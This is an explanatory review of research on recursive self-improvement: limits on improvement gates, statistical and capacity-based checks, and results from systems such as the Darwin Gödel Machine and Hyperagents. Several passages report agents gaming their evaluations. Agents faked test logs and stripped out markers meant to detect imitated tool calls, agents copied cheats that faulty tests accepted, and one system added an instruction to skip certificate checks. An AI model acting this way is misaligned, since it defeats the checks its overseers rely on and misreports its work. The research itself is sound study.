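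4. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0, which is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement and isn't complete.

The candidate always finishes because the gate inside it always halts. The same argument works for any score that depends only on how a program behaves, as long as at least two possible behaviors score differently. It also covers groups of agents in which one proposes changes and another reviews them, since a single program can simulate the whole group.

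Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what programs do. Their proof adds explicit instructions for building a candidate that exploits the gate.

Finding one improvement can't be done reliably either, though it might seem easier than judging every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues considered a search program that can read the code that generates the candidates, and only has to return an improvement whenever there is one. The search fails when the first candidate is a program that outputs 0 if the search returns it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of the current system. If the search returns the first candidate, that candidate is not an improvement. If it returns a copy or nothing, the first candidate was an improvement and the search missed it.

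Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate that flips coins made the right decision at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, and halted however the coins landed, an ordinary program could try every sequence of flips and take the more likely decision. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out.

Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. A system that sees enough of the gate's decisions may also learn to predict them. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, but that isn't evidence that a person would judge better.

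### What the theorem leaves open

This worst-case result shows that every gate makes a mistake somewhere, but not how often it makes mistakes on ordinary candidates. A faster sorting routine, for example, doesn't normally contain a copy of the gate and do the opposite of what the gate predicts. A gate could reject every candidate it can't assess and still accept many useful ones.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. A gate that demands proofs can accept some improvements, but it still misses infinitely many. To prove that a candidate beats the current system, it has to prove that the current system falls short, which may mean proving that a program runs forever. If a proof system could always do this, we could find out whether any given program ever outputs 1 by running it while searching for a proof that it never will. Eventually, either the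 program would output 1 or the search would find a proof. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can decide this for every program.

A gate that misses infinitely many improvements may still accept infinitely many others, and most of those it misses may be of no use to anybody. The theorem becomes more relevant when the system proposing changes can model its gate. EURISKO's heuristic H59 came close to doing this when it exploited the rule for assigning credit.

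### Rising scores, falling performance

The guarantees hold again once the gate sets limits. Suppose it considers at most 100 candidates, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and runs each for at most a million steps. It can then run them all and return the first that beats the current system within those limits. The limits can change from round to round, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

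The contrary candidate no longer works. It would have to run the entire gate within its own million steps, but the gate takes longer than that because it may run every candidate for a million steps. The contrary candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

These guarantees apply only to performance within the limits, and a series of accepted changes can raise that score while making the system worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of programs. With ten tasks, the chain looks like this:

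| Version | Correct and in time | Correct but too late | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each version speeds up one answer and stops producing another that was correct but slow. The gate registers only the gain, because it already counted the slow answer as a failure. None of these programs contains a copy of the gate or code for fooling it. A chart of the test scores would show steady improvement while the system lost half its true capability.

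The example is artificial, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the loss. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast scores can diverge when the system adapts to the schedule of longer tests. Pu and colleagues cite a similar case from practice, described in 2026 work by Song and colleagues, in which a model's reviews of code became more favorable while the code got worse.

### Accepting a small chance of error

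Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The test compares each candidate with the current version on fresh examples and accepts it only if its advantage is unlikely to be due to luck.

A single test of this kind is familiar, but a self-modifying system may run thousands. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless candidate, then 40 useless candidates have an 87% chance of getting at least one acceptance between them. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a total allowance of 5% among all the tests the system will ever run. Test number *k* gets

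0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1))

which is 2.5% for the first test, about 0.8% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. However long the list gets, the total never exceeds 5%, so neither does the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. This holds only if each test is valid, the standard of success stays fixed, and the system can't alter the tests or the record of the allowance.

The drawback is that later candidates face stricter tests. A slightly better candidate might win 55% of its comparisons. In one setup with up to 512 comparisons, such a candidate had a 29% chance of passing at the usual 5% significance level, but under a 5% chance at the stricter level for the tenth test. Even the best possible test at that stricter level would have accepted it less than 15% of the time with so few comparisons.

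A reasonable amount of additional data solves this problem. According to a formula in the paper, this candidate needs about 2,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing the first test, and about 5,800 to have the same chance of passing the thousandth. The size of the improvement matters much more. A candidate that wins only 50.5% of its comparisons needs 100 times as much data. If a system's improvements get smaller as it runs, checking them could take far more resources than producing them.

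If the system never collects more data per candidate, its progress may stop altogether. Suppose the evidence from one test can never be more than 1,000 times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. The chance of accepting a real improvement is then at most 1,000 times that test's share of the allowance. Those shares add up to 0.05, so the system accepts at most 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 real improvements on average, even if it runs forever. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that some gates can allow an unlimited number of improvements while keeping the total risk limited, but others can't.

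Strict testing doesn't always improve the final result much. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which a system adjusted a program for numerical integration. With only a quick check on eight examples, the system adopted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. When candidates also had to pass the strict test, it never adopted one. But the final success rate rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and the system needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. When the researchers required more accurate answers from the program, the quick check made no mistakes, so the extra testing had no benefit.

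### When a model can fit anything

Statistical tests also become less informative if a system can make its models flexible enough to fit whatever data it has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied this problem in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, using a standard measure of flexibility called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or capacity. The capacity of a range of models is the largest number of data points for which the range contains a model matching each possible set of labels.

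Suppose the points lie on a line and each is labeled plus or minus. A simple model cuts the line once and assigns plus to one side and minus to the other. Models like this can match any labels on two points, but they can't produce plus, minus, plus on three, so their capacity is 2. A polynomial model of degree *d* can switch sign up to *d* times, which gives a capacity of *d* + 1. With degree 9, some model will fit any ten points perfectly, even if the labels came from coin flips, so a perfect score on those ten is no evidence that the model will label an eleventh correctly.

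Wang and colleagues imagine an agent that raises the degree by one whenever this increases its utility. Each change may look like an improvement given the data the agent has, but without a cap, its capacity can grow indefinitely.

Their main theorem is that an agent can reliably learn from examples, whatever their source, if and only if the set of all models it could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes has finite capacity. "Reliably" means that some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best reachable model with high probability.

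Unlimited capacity is a problem however many examples the agent has. If it has 1,000, there is some set of 2,000 points that the reachable models can label in every possible way. If coin flips determine the labels, the agent can only guess at the points it hasn't seen, which are at least half of them. On average it therefore gets at least a quarter of all the points wrong, even though one of the reachable models gets every point right.

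Limiting the capacity of each type of model separately isn't enough. Even if each type contains only one fixed model, and so has a capacity of 0, an agent that can switch among enough types can match any labels.

### A validated gain and a cap

Wang and colleagues propose that a gate should accept a change only if it meets two requirements:

- **A validated improvement.** The error rate on held-out data has to fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most that the measured error rate of any allowed model is likely to differ from its true error rate, and τ is a margin chosen in advance.
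- **A capacity cap.** All the models that the change makes available have to belong to a family, also chosen in advance, whose capacity is at most *K*.

For example, suppose ε is 2 percentage points, τ is 1 point, and the measured error rate falls from 30% to 25%. The old model's true error rate is then probably at least 28% and the new model's at most 27%, which would make the true improvement at least one point. Because ε bounds the gap between measured and true error for every model in the family at once, the agent can test any number of candidates on the same held-out data, provided that the family and the thresholds don't depend on that data.

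These requirements put a firm limit on progress. If the system starts with an error rate of 30% and the best model in the family has 10%, a margin of one point allows at most 20 accepted changes. A larger family may contain better models, but it needs more data, because ε is roughly proportional to

√((*K* + log(1/δ)) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of held-out examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Taking the two sides as equal for illustration, with δ at 5%, a capacity of 10 and 10,000 examples give an ε of 3.6 points. With a capacity of 1,000, ε rises to about 32 points, and the measured error rate would have to fall by more than 63 points. To bring ε back down to 3.6 points, the system would need about 770,000 examples. Growth under this gate therefore depends on a supply of data from outside.

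The guarantee also fails if the agent can edit the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or checking changes to it with a second gate. The second gate would need protecting too, and they don't claim to have solved this problem.

### How much the capacity condition rules out

A system that breaks the capacity condition loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but it may still learn well from the data it actually gets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than these guarantees suggest.

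An agent pursuing its own utility can provably outgrow its ability to learn, but the proof assumes its utility function directly rewards extra capacity. An agent whose utility depends only on accuracy might not keep expanding.

On a computer with fixed memory, capacity is always finite. A model stored in *N* bits can take at most 2ᴺ forms, so its capacity can't exceed *N*. For one gigabyte, this limit is 8 billion, which satisfies the theorem but could require billions of examples. It is therefore more useful to compare capacity with the amount of data available. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), by the same researchers, makes this point about human feedback. It argues that a system with too much capacity can treat each correction as an isolated exception and leave its general behavior unchanged.

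Low capacity doesn't guarantee learning either. Wang and colleagues give the example of learning a single cutoff among the whole numbers, a task with a capacity of only 1. An agent that has cut its memory down to a fixed number of states can't learn the cutoff reliably, because data that call for different cutoffs eventually leave it in the same state.

### Three gates, three kinds of change

The costs of these gates are easiest to compare on particular changes. Suppose a system that answers questions considers three changes to itself:

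| Change | Gate that requires a proof | Test with a time limit | Validated gain and capacity cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code with identical answers | Accepts it if the proof is within reach | Accepts it only if more correct answers arrive in time | Rejects it, because the error rate stays the same |
| Retraining the same model on new data | Probably never finds a proof | Accepts it if the test score rises | Accepts it if the error rate falls far enough |
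| Switching to a much larger model | Probably never finds a proof | May reject a better model for being slow | Rejects it if it exceeds the cap, however good it is |

The proof gate is the most likely to stall, because it is hard to prove anything about most changes to a learning system. The time-limited test lets the system keep changing, but it misses improvements that appear only after the time limit and can approve changes that turn out to be harmful after it. The capacity cap prevents the system from moving to models that its data can't support, but it also rules out some that would have worked.

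The top row matters most for recursive self-improvement. Faster code can help a system produce and test its next changes, but a gate that checks only error rates doesn't measure this benefit. The Gödel machine's utility function includes it, because it accounts for computing time and everything the machine will do later, but the machine can use the faster code only if it finds the proof.

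## How far do coding agents get when tests choose the changes?

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself and then tests the new version on programming tasks, without first requiring a proof that the rewrite will help. Its results therefore measure capability as the share of tasks an agent solves.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent. It had a language model whose weights never changed and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them completely. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

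1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, and another 50 if it can still edit code. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive.

A child with a poor score stays in the archive as long as it works. The score matters mostly in the first step, where each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

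1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be picked.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and requests from open-source projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The useful changes were fairly ordinary. One replaced the tool that overwrote files with one that swaps a specific piece of text, and many later agents descended from that version. Others made the agent try a task several times and pick the best attempt.

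The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The drop suggests that the search partly favored agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

### What self-modification and the archive added

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
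| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every change, the system still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench. The other 11 points are evidence of recursive self-improvement, since the only difference was that improved agents did the rewriting. This evidence is limited because the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version without self-modification, and the gap on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50. However, three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

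The archive made a bigger difference. Only about half of the full system's children could still edit code, and without an archive a bad rewrite becomes the parent of everything that follows. The best SWE-bench agent also had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only proven improvements would have rejected both.

Some of the gains carried over to other models and tasks. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on that benchmark. But the Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by only about one point when switched to either of two Claude models, so the paper's claim that the improvements generalize across models is too strong.

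### A perfect score for the wrong reason

The agents sometimes cheated. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the system's developers, describes an agent that faked a log of tests it had never run. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, and the agent later treated its code as tested.

Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix this fault. Their software added markers to the record of every real tool call, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a call. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two rewrites by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect imitated calls. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored 1.67, so a search based on the score alone would have selected the agent that removed the markers.

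The agents couldn't see the code that calculated this score. Cheating was more common when they could see it, but even when it was hidden, an agent could still cheat by changing what the score measured.

### Did the improvement procedure improve?

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also be good at rewriting agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that these two abilities often don't match. Its search rates each agent by the combined results of its descendants, and the system beat earlier ones in less time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead has the agent compare several agents' attempts at the same task before a rewrite. Earlier systems showed it a single attempt, usually a failure.

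*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, provides a more direct test. In the original, a fixed routine decides what the agent should try to change, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made that routine editable too. They first ran the new system on reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. Then they froze the rewriting procedure the system had developed and used it to produce agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

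In 50 rounds, the transferred system typically produced a grader that scored 0.63, while the original procedure's best grader typically scored 0. Moving only the rewriting procedure to the new task raised the score by 0.62, compared with 0.10 for moving only the agent that had done the earlier tasks. So the procedure had improved, and the improvement carried over to a new kind of task. The improved procedure kept a history of scores and wrote notes for later rounds, including one about a change that had overcorrected and left a paper reviewer that accepted 94% of submissions.

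The starting agent's score of 0 exaggerates the difference, because the agent didn't give its answers in the required format and part of the gain came from fixing that. The advantage also mostly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the system could keep rewriting its procedure, it reached 0.64 with the transferred start and 0.61 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. This looks more like a head start than acceleration, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

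In *Hyperagents*, the tests and the main rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets part of the standard evolve. An AI reviewer grades the coding agent's work alongside the usual tests, and new versions of both the agent and the reviewer compete. The reviewer stays frozen for a set period. A challenger can replace it only by doing better on a fixed set of code changes already known to have been accepted or rejected, with a bonus for rejecting work that the old reviewer wrongly accepted. After a replacement, the system deletes the old reviewer's scores to avoid mixing two standards.

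The researchers compared this system with a search that used only fixed tests. Both searches ran with the model at low effort, meaning that it did relatively little reasoning before it answered. These are the scores on DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark, for tasks that neither search had seen:

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra in a standard scaffold | Fixed tests | Evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
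| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The search with the evolving reviewer kept finding better agents after the search without it had stopped. But its scaffold's lead over the standard one fell from 13.3 points at low reasoning effort to 2.7 at high effort, so more reasoning by the model seems to replace much of what the better scaffold provided. The system also couldn't freely change its standard of success, because every new reviewer had to do well on answers from outside the loop.

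### When do gains have to fade?

When a search stops finding better agents, it may have hit a ceiling or it may just have slowed down. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, worked out when gains have to fade. If quality starts at *V* and can never exceed *B*, and *g*ₜ is the gain in round *t*, then

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*

A system that starts at 0.2 on a scale with a maximum of 1 can gain at most 0.8, however long it runs. So at most 16 rounds can add 0.05 or more, and the gains must eventually shrink toward zero.

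They argue that an agent faces a ceiling like this if it always draws on the same set of possible changes, and that it needs a growing set to get past it. (Strictly, a fixed set might have no ceiling, because an infinite set could contain better and better versions without limit.) They expect that a system with a frozen model can still enlarge its set by rewriting its scaffold. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check fixes it couldn't check before. They assume that the frozen model still imposes some final ceiling, but that ceiling may be far above where the system starts. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score without changing its model's weights.

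Shrinking gains alone don't prove that there is a ceiling, so Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues go too far when they add that an agent whose gains keep shrinking must level off. Suppose the gain in round *t* is 1/*t*, giving gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These shrink toward zero, but their total has no limit, because the third and fourth gains add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four, the next eight, the next sixteen and so on. If the gains were 1/*t*² instead, they would also shrink toward zero, but their total would never pass about 1.64.

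The 1/*t* case would count as runaway growth in capability, but the growth would be extremely slow. The total takes 12,367 rounds to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

Benchmarks add another difficulty because scores can't exceed 100%. If an agent fails 50% of tasks, then 25%, then 12.5%, its gains halve each round, from 25 percentage points to 12.5. But the number of tasks it attempts per failure doubles each round, from 2 to 4 to 8, so the same results can look like either slowing progress or exponential growth.

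### Benchmark runs and real programming sessions

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two Claude models four rounds each to fix 55 real software bugs. With three kinds of feedback and five repeats, this came to 1,650 runs. The average gain in the best score so far, in percentage points, fell with each revision:

| Model | First revision | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
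| Claude Sonnet | 15.6 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

Three revisions are too few to tell what kind of decline this is. If Haiku's gains had followed the 1/*t* pattern after the first revision, they would have been 9.7, 4.9 and 3.2, which is not far from the actual gains. Sonnet's gains fell faster.

Some of the decline also comes from the experiment's design. The loop stopped as soon as a task passed, so solved tasks added zeros to the later averages and the remaining tasks were harder. More importantly, the agents revised their answers and not their own scaffolds, so the runs provide little evidence about what happens when a system enlarges the set of changes it can reach.

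Using more agents didn't solve the problem, and the extra activity was a poor substitute for a more capable model. Choosing the best answer from a group can't exceed what its best member can do. A majority vote can, but only if the agents fail on different tasks, and in this experiment most agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

The researchers also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed tended to fall as the session went on. The amount of code changed measures activity rather than importance, since a small edit can matter more than a large one.

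The pattern was much the same in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. The amount of change per commit shrank by a factor of about 0.86 in those sessions and 0.77 in the AI-assisted ones. Programmers normally make big changes first and then tidy up, so the decline doesn't require a fixed set of possible changes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their data don't establish the cause. They propose, but haven't run, an experiment that keeps the model fixed while giving it more and more abilities, ending with the ability to write tools and keep them for later rounds. A rise in the number of tasks the model could solve in many attempts would support their explanation.

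### Why better checks allow more improvement

Even if a system can reach better versions of itself, it has to recognize them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which surveys 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that these systems use from most to least reliable:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A proof checker | Works for relatively few tasks |
| Running the result | A set of software tests | Wrong code can still pass |
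| A learned judge | A language model that grades answers | Makes mistakes that the system can learn to exploit |
| The model's own judgment | Its confidence in an answer | Can reward confident mistakes |

The survey finds that systems have generally improved most when they used signals near the top. A loop builds on whatever its gate accepts, so a false improvement becomes the starting point for later changes. A proof checker keeps out false proofs no matter how many rounds the system runs. But when a model's reward is its own confidence, its most confident mistakes get the highest reward, and training on them can make the model even more confident in them.

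In one experiment the survey describes, models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round led them to add more new information again.

The survey calls the ranking a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Proof checkers and software tests exist mainly for mathematics and programming, which may be easier to improve in for other reasons, such as plentiful training data. ELITE is a partial exception because it improved without a task score, though it still needed its mechanical checks.

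### What spreads when a test accepts a cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see what happens when tests accept the wrong code. Each agent got a programming task with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited code aimed at specific test inputs, and an agent could stop and report the problem instead. In many experiments, the agents could also read a record of their teammates' work, where an automatic check had labeled anything that passed the visible tests as accepted.

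Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Far fewer agents copied the same cheat when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the record as examples of how to pass the tests, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

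Telling agents how their code would be accepted was sometimes enough to encourage cheating, even without an example. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when the researchers left out that sentence and gave them an empty team record.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbors. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is growth in activity, in that one cheat led to more, but it could not spread beyond the 256 agents in each network.

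Copying doesn't explain all of the cheating. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so 11% is about 21 agents, and at most six of them could have seen the original cheat by then. Seeing honest teammates fail may have influenced the rest. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record.

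The effect also depended on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

None of these agents changed its weights or scaffold, and the habit of cheating mostly disappeared once the evidence of it was no longer in the conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, while 32% of the other agents cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A self-modifying system can make a bad habit persist by writing it into its own code, as Hyperagents did with its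 instruction to skip security certificate checks.

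## Can unlimited growth from a system's own output be proved or ruled out?

An experiment ends after some number of rounds, so it can't show whether a system would keep improving forever, but a proof can cover every future round if its assumptions hold. *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) offers a proof that an agent that takes in its own output grows without limit once it passes a threshold. Other theorists have argued that a closed system can add almost nothing to itself. Both claims can be true because they concern different quantities, neither of which is capability.

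### The Noise-to-Meaning model

Ando's agent repeatedly turns random noise into "meaning" and stores the result. One round is

C(t+1) = U(C(t), Ψ(N(t), C(t)))

where C(t) is the context, or everything in the agent's memory at round t, and N(t) is noise that comes from its own earlier outputs. Ψ combines the noise and the context into a new piece of meaning, and U writes it into memory. In a language model, Ψ would be the model producing text with some randomness in its choice of words, and U might add the text to a growing transcript.

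Ando measures the size of the context and the amount of information, Ω, that each new piece of meaning contributes. The threshold, Γ, serves both as a context size and as a minimum gain. The growth theorem needs three assumptions:

- At some point, the context becomes larger than Γ.
- From then on, every new piece of meaning has an Ω of at least Γ.
- Every update enlarges the context by at least δ × Ω, where δ is a fixed positive number.

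The proof is that each round past the threshold adds at least δ × Γ to the context, so k rounds add at least k × δ × Γ, and the context eventually exceeds any fixed size. For example, if δ is 0.5 and Γ is 10, the context grows by at least 5 units a round, or 5,000 in a thousand rounds.

The proof is valid, but its second assumption is that an agent fed its own output keeps finding something new in it forever, which is what the proof would need to derive.

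In one case, Ando tries to derive a minimum gain. He measures the gain by how many bits a standard compression method saves, and argues that it saves at least one bit on every non-empty string. No lossless method can do that. The one-bit strings 0 and 1 would both have to shrink to the empty string, the only shorter one, and could then no longer be told apart. And if every possible string counted as a gain, gibberish would count too.

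### What randomness adds

Ando also assumes that Ψ rarely or never turns two different noise inputs into the same meaning, and uses this to argue that the context can't settle into a fixed state. But a context can keep changing without growing. In Ando's smallest example, the memory holds one bit and a random bit replaces it every round, so the memory never settles but stays the same size.

The growth proof doesn't use randomness, so the theorem doesn't support Ando's suggestion that developers could stop the growth by making the model choose its words deterministically. A deterministic program can also grow forever, for example by writing the next whole number into its memory every round.

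Ando tested the loop on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. With random word choice, the context grew by about 22 tokens a round and reached 218 tokens after ten rounds. Because it grew in size at a steady pace, each doubling took longer than the last. With deterministic choice, the context settled at 9 tokens after two rounds.

In practice, growth would be even slower. Ando estimates that the computation needed for each round rises roughly with the square of the context's length, so a machine of fixed speed would take about eight times as long in total to reach twice the length.

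Ando also claims that a context that starts below the threshold stays below it, but if Γ is 10, a context of size 9 can gain 5 in one round and reach 14. Another claim is that the context becomes infinite by a definite date, but the proof gives only a minimum gain per round, and a context that grows at that minimum is finite on every date. The short program that Ando offers as a numerical check has a threshold of 10 and a memory that only ever holds 0 or 1, so it never reaches the growth it is supposed to demonstrate.

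Ando extends the model to groups of agents that share their output. If the combined output is always worth at least 10% more than the sum of its parts, each of four agents grows at least 4.4 times as fast as it would alone, though still at a steady rate. Ando derives exponential growth in a later theorem by also assuming a branching number above 1, meaning that each round's gains are a fixed multiple, greater than 1, of the last round's.

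### Evolution with a perfect judge

Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, derived continued gains instead of assuming them, but his derivation relies on a device that nobody can build. *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) describes a single program that evolves to print larger and larger whole numbers. It might start as a program that just prints 1. In each round a random mutation rewrites the program, and the new version replaces the old one if it prints a larger number.

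A mutation can be any program that takes the current version as input and outputs a new one. A mutation n bits long has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short mutations are much more likely than long ones. Chaitin measures progress against BB(N), the largest number that a program of at most N bits can output. BB(N) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

Applying the rule requires knowing whether a mutated program will ever finish. A program that has run for a year without printing anything may print an enormous number tomorrow or run forever. No computer can determine which for every program, so Chaitin gives his model an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly. The oracle also rejects mutations that never finish.

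With the oracle in place, Chaitin compares three ways of searching. These are rough figures that ignore constants and logarithms:

| How the search works | Mutations needed to reach BB(N) | With N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch every time | 2ᴺ | 10³⁰ |
| Random mutations that build on earlier successes | N² | 10,000 |
| Someone picks the right mutations in order | N | 100 |

Surprisingly, random mutation (second row) comes much closer to deliberate design than to blind search. The explanation involves the halting probability, the chance that a program written by flipping coins eventually finishes. Its first N binary digits are enough to work out which programs of up to N bits finish, and therefore which of them outputs the largest number.

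The evolving program stores an estimate of this probability that is never too high. Mutation k adds 1/2ᵏ to the estimate. If the new estimate is too high, the mutated program searches forever for halting programs that don't exist, and the oracle rejects it. Suppose the halting probability were 0.65. Adding 1/2 works. Adding another 1/4 fails, because 0.75 is too high. Adding 1/8 instead gives 0.625, which works. These three attempts determine the first three binary digits of the probability, which are 1, 0 and 1.

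Someone who tries the mutations in order therefore needs about N attempts for N digits. In a random search, mutation k turns up roughly once in every k attempts, because it takes about log₂ k bits to write down k. Waiting for all N mutations takes roughly 1 + 2 + 3 + … + N attempts, or about N²/2. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) gives a more careful bound, proportional to N²(log N)².

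Whether this process accelerates depends on what you count. Each new digit takes longer to find than the last, but the number the program names grows faster than any computable function, which is runaway growth in capability at one very narrow task.

Chaitin's model is close to the opposite of an unchecked search, since an oracle checks every mutation perfectly and the evolving program can't alter it. Chaitin acknowledges that the program's "inspiration" ultimately comes from the oracle. If a time limit replaced the oracle, the search could keep only programs that finish in time, and there would be a largest number it could reach. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) cites a more general result that Chaitin's model meets a formal definition of open-ended evolution, which no decidable system with computable dynamics can meet.

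### How much can a closed program add to itself?

A deterministic program with no oracle and no outside input can add very little algorithmic information to itself. A program's algorithmic information, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), the computer scientist Matt Mahoney asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents get no outside advice and face no outside test. He then drafted one. According to Yampolskiy's summary in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), each program in Mahoney's model prints its own successor when it receives a special input, and each successor does better at a fixed goal.

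Anyone who has the first version can produce the millionth by generating the next version 999,999 times. A complete description of version n therefore needs only the first version, a short fixed instruction and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. After a million versions the program has gained about 20 bits of information, and after a trillion about 40.

This is compatible with Ando's theorem. A closed deterministic program can fill its memory with text that a much shorter program could reproduce. Ando's agent also uses randomness, so its algorithmic information can rise quickly, but the algorithmic information in a growing list of coin flips does too.

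Algorithmic information is a poor measure of what a program can do, so Yampolskiy goes too far in taking Mahoney's result to imply that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity and Intelligence*, imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. By this measure, the winner is no more complex than the rules of the simulation. But adding "a bucket of random bits" to a system would raise its complexity without teaching it anything.

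AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a learning procedure, both short, and used no human games. If we fix the seed for its random choices, Mahoney's argument applies, and a million rounds of training add only about 20 bits. Yet it went from playing badly to playing better than any human. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard measures miss this improvement because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best strategy from the rules alone.

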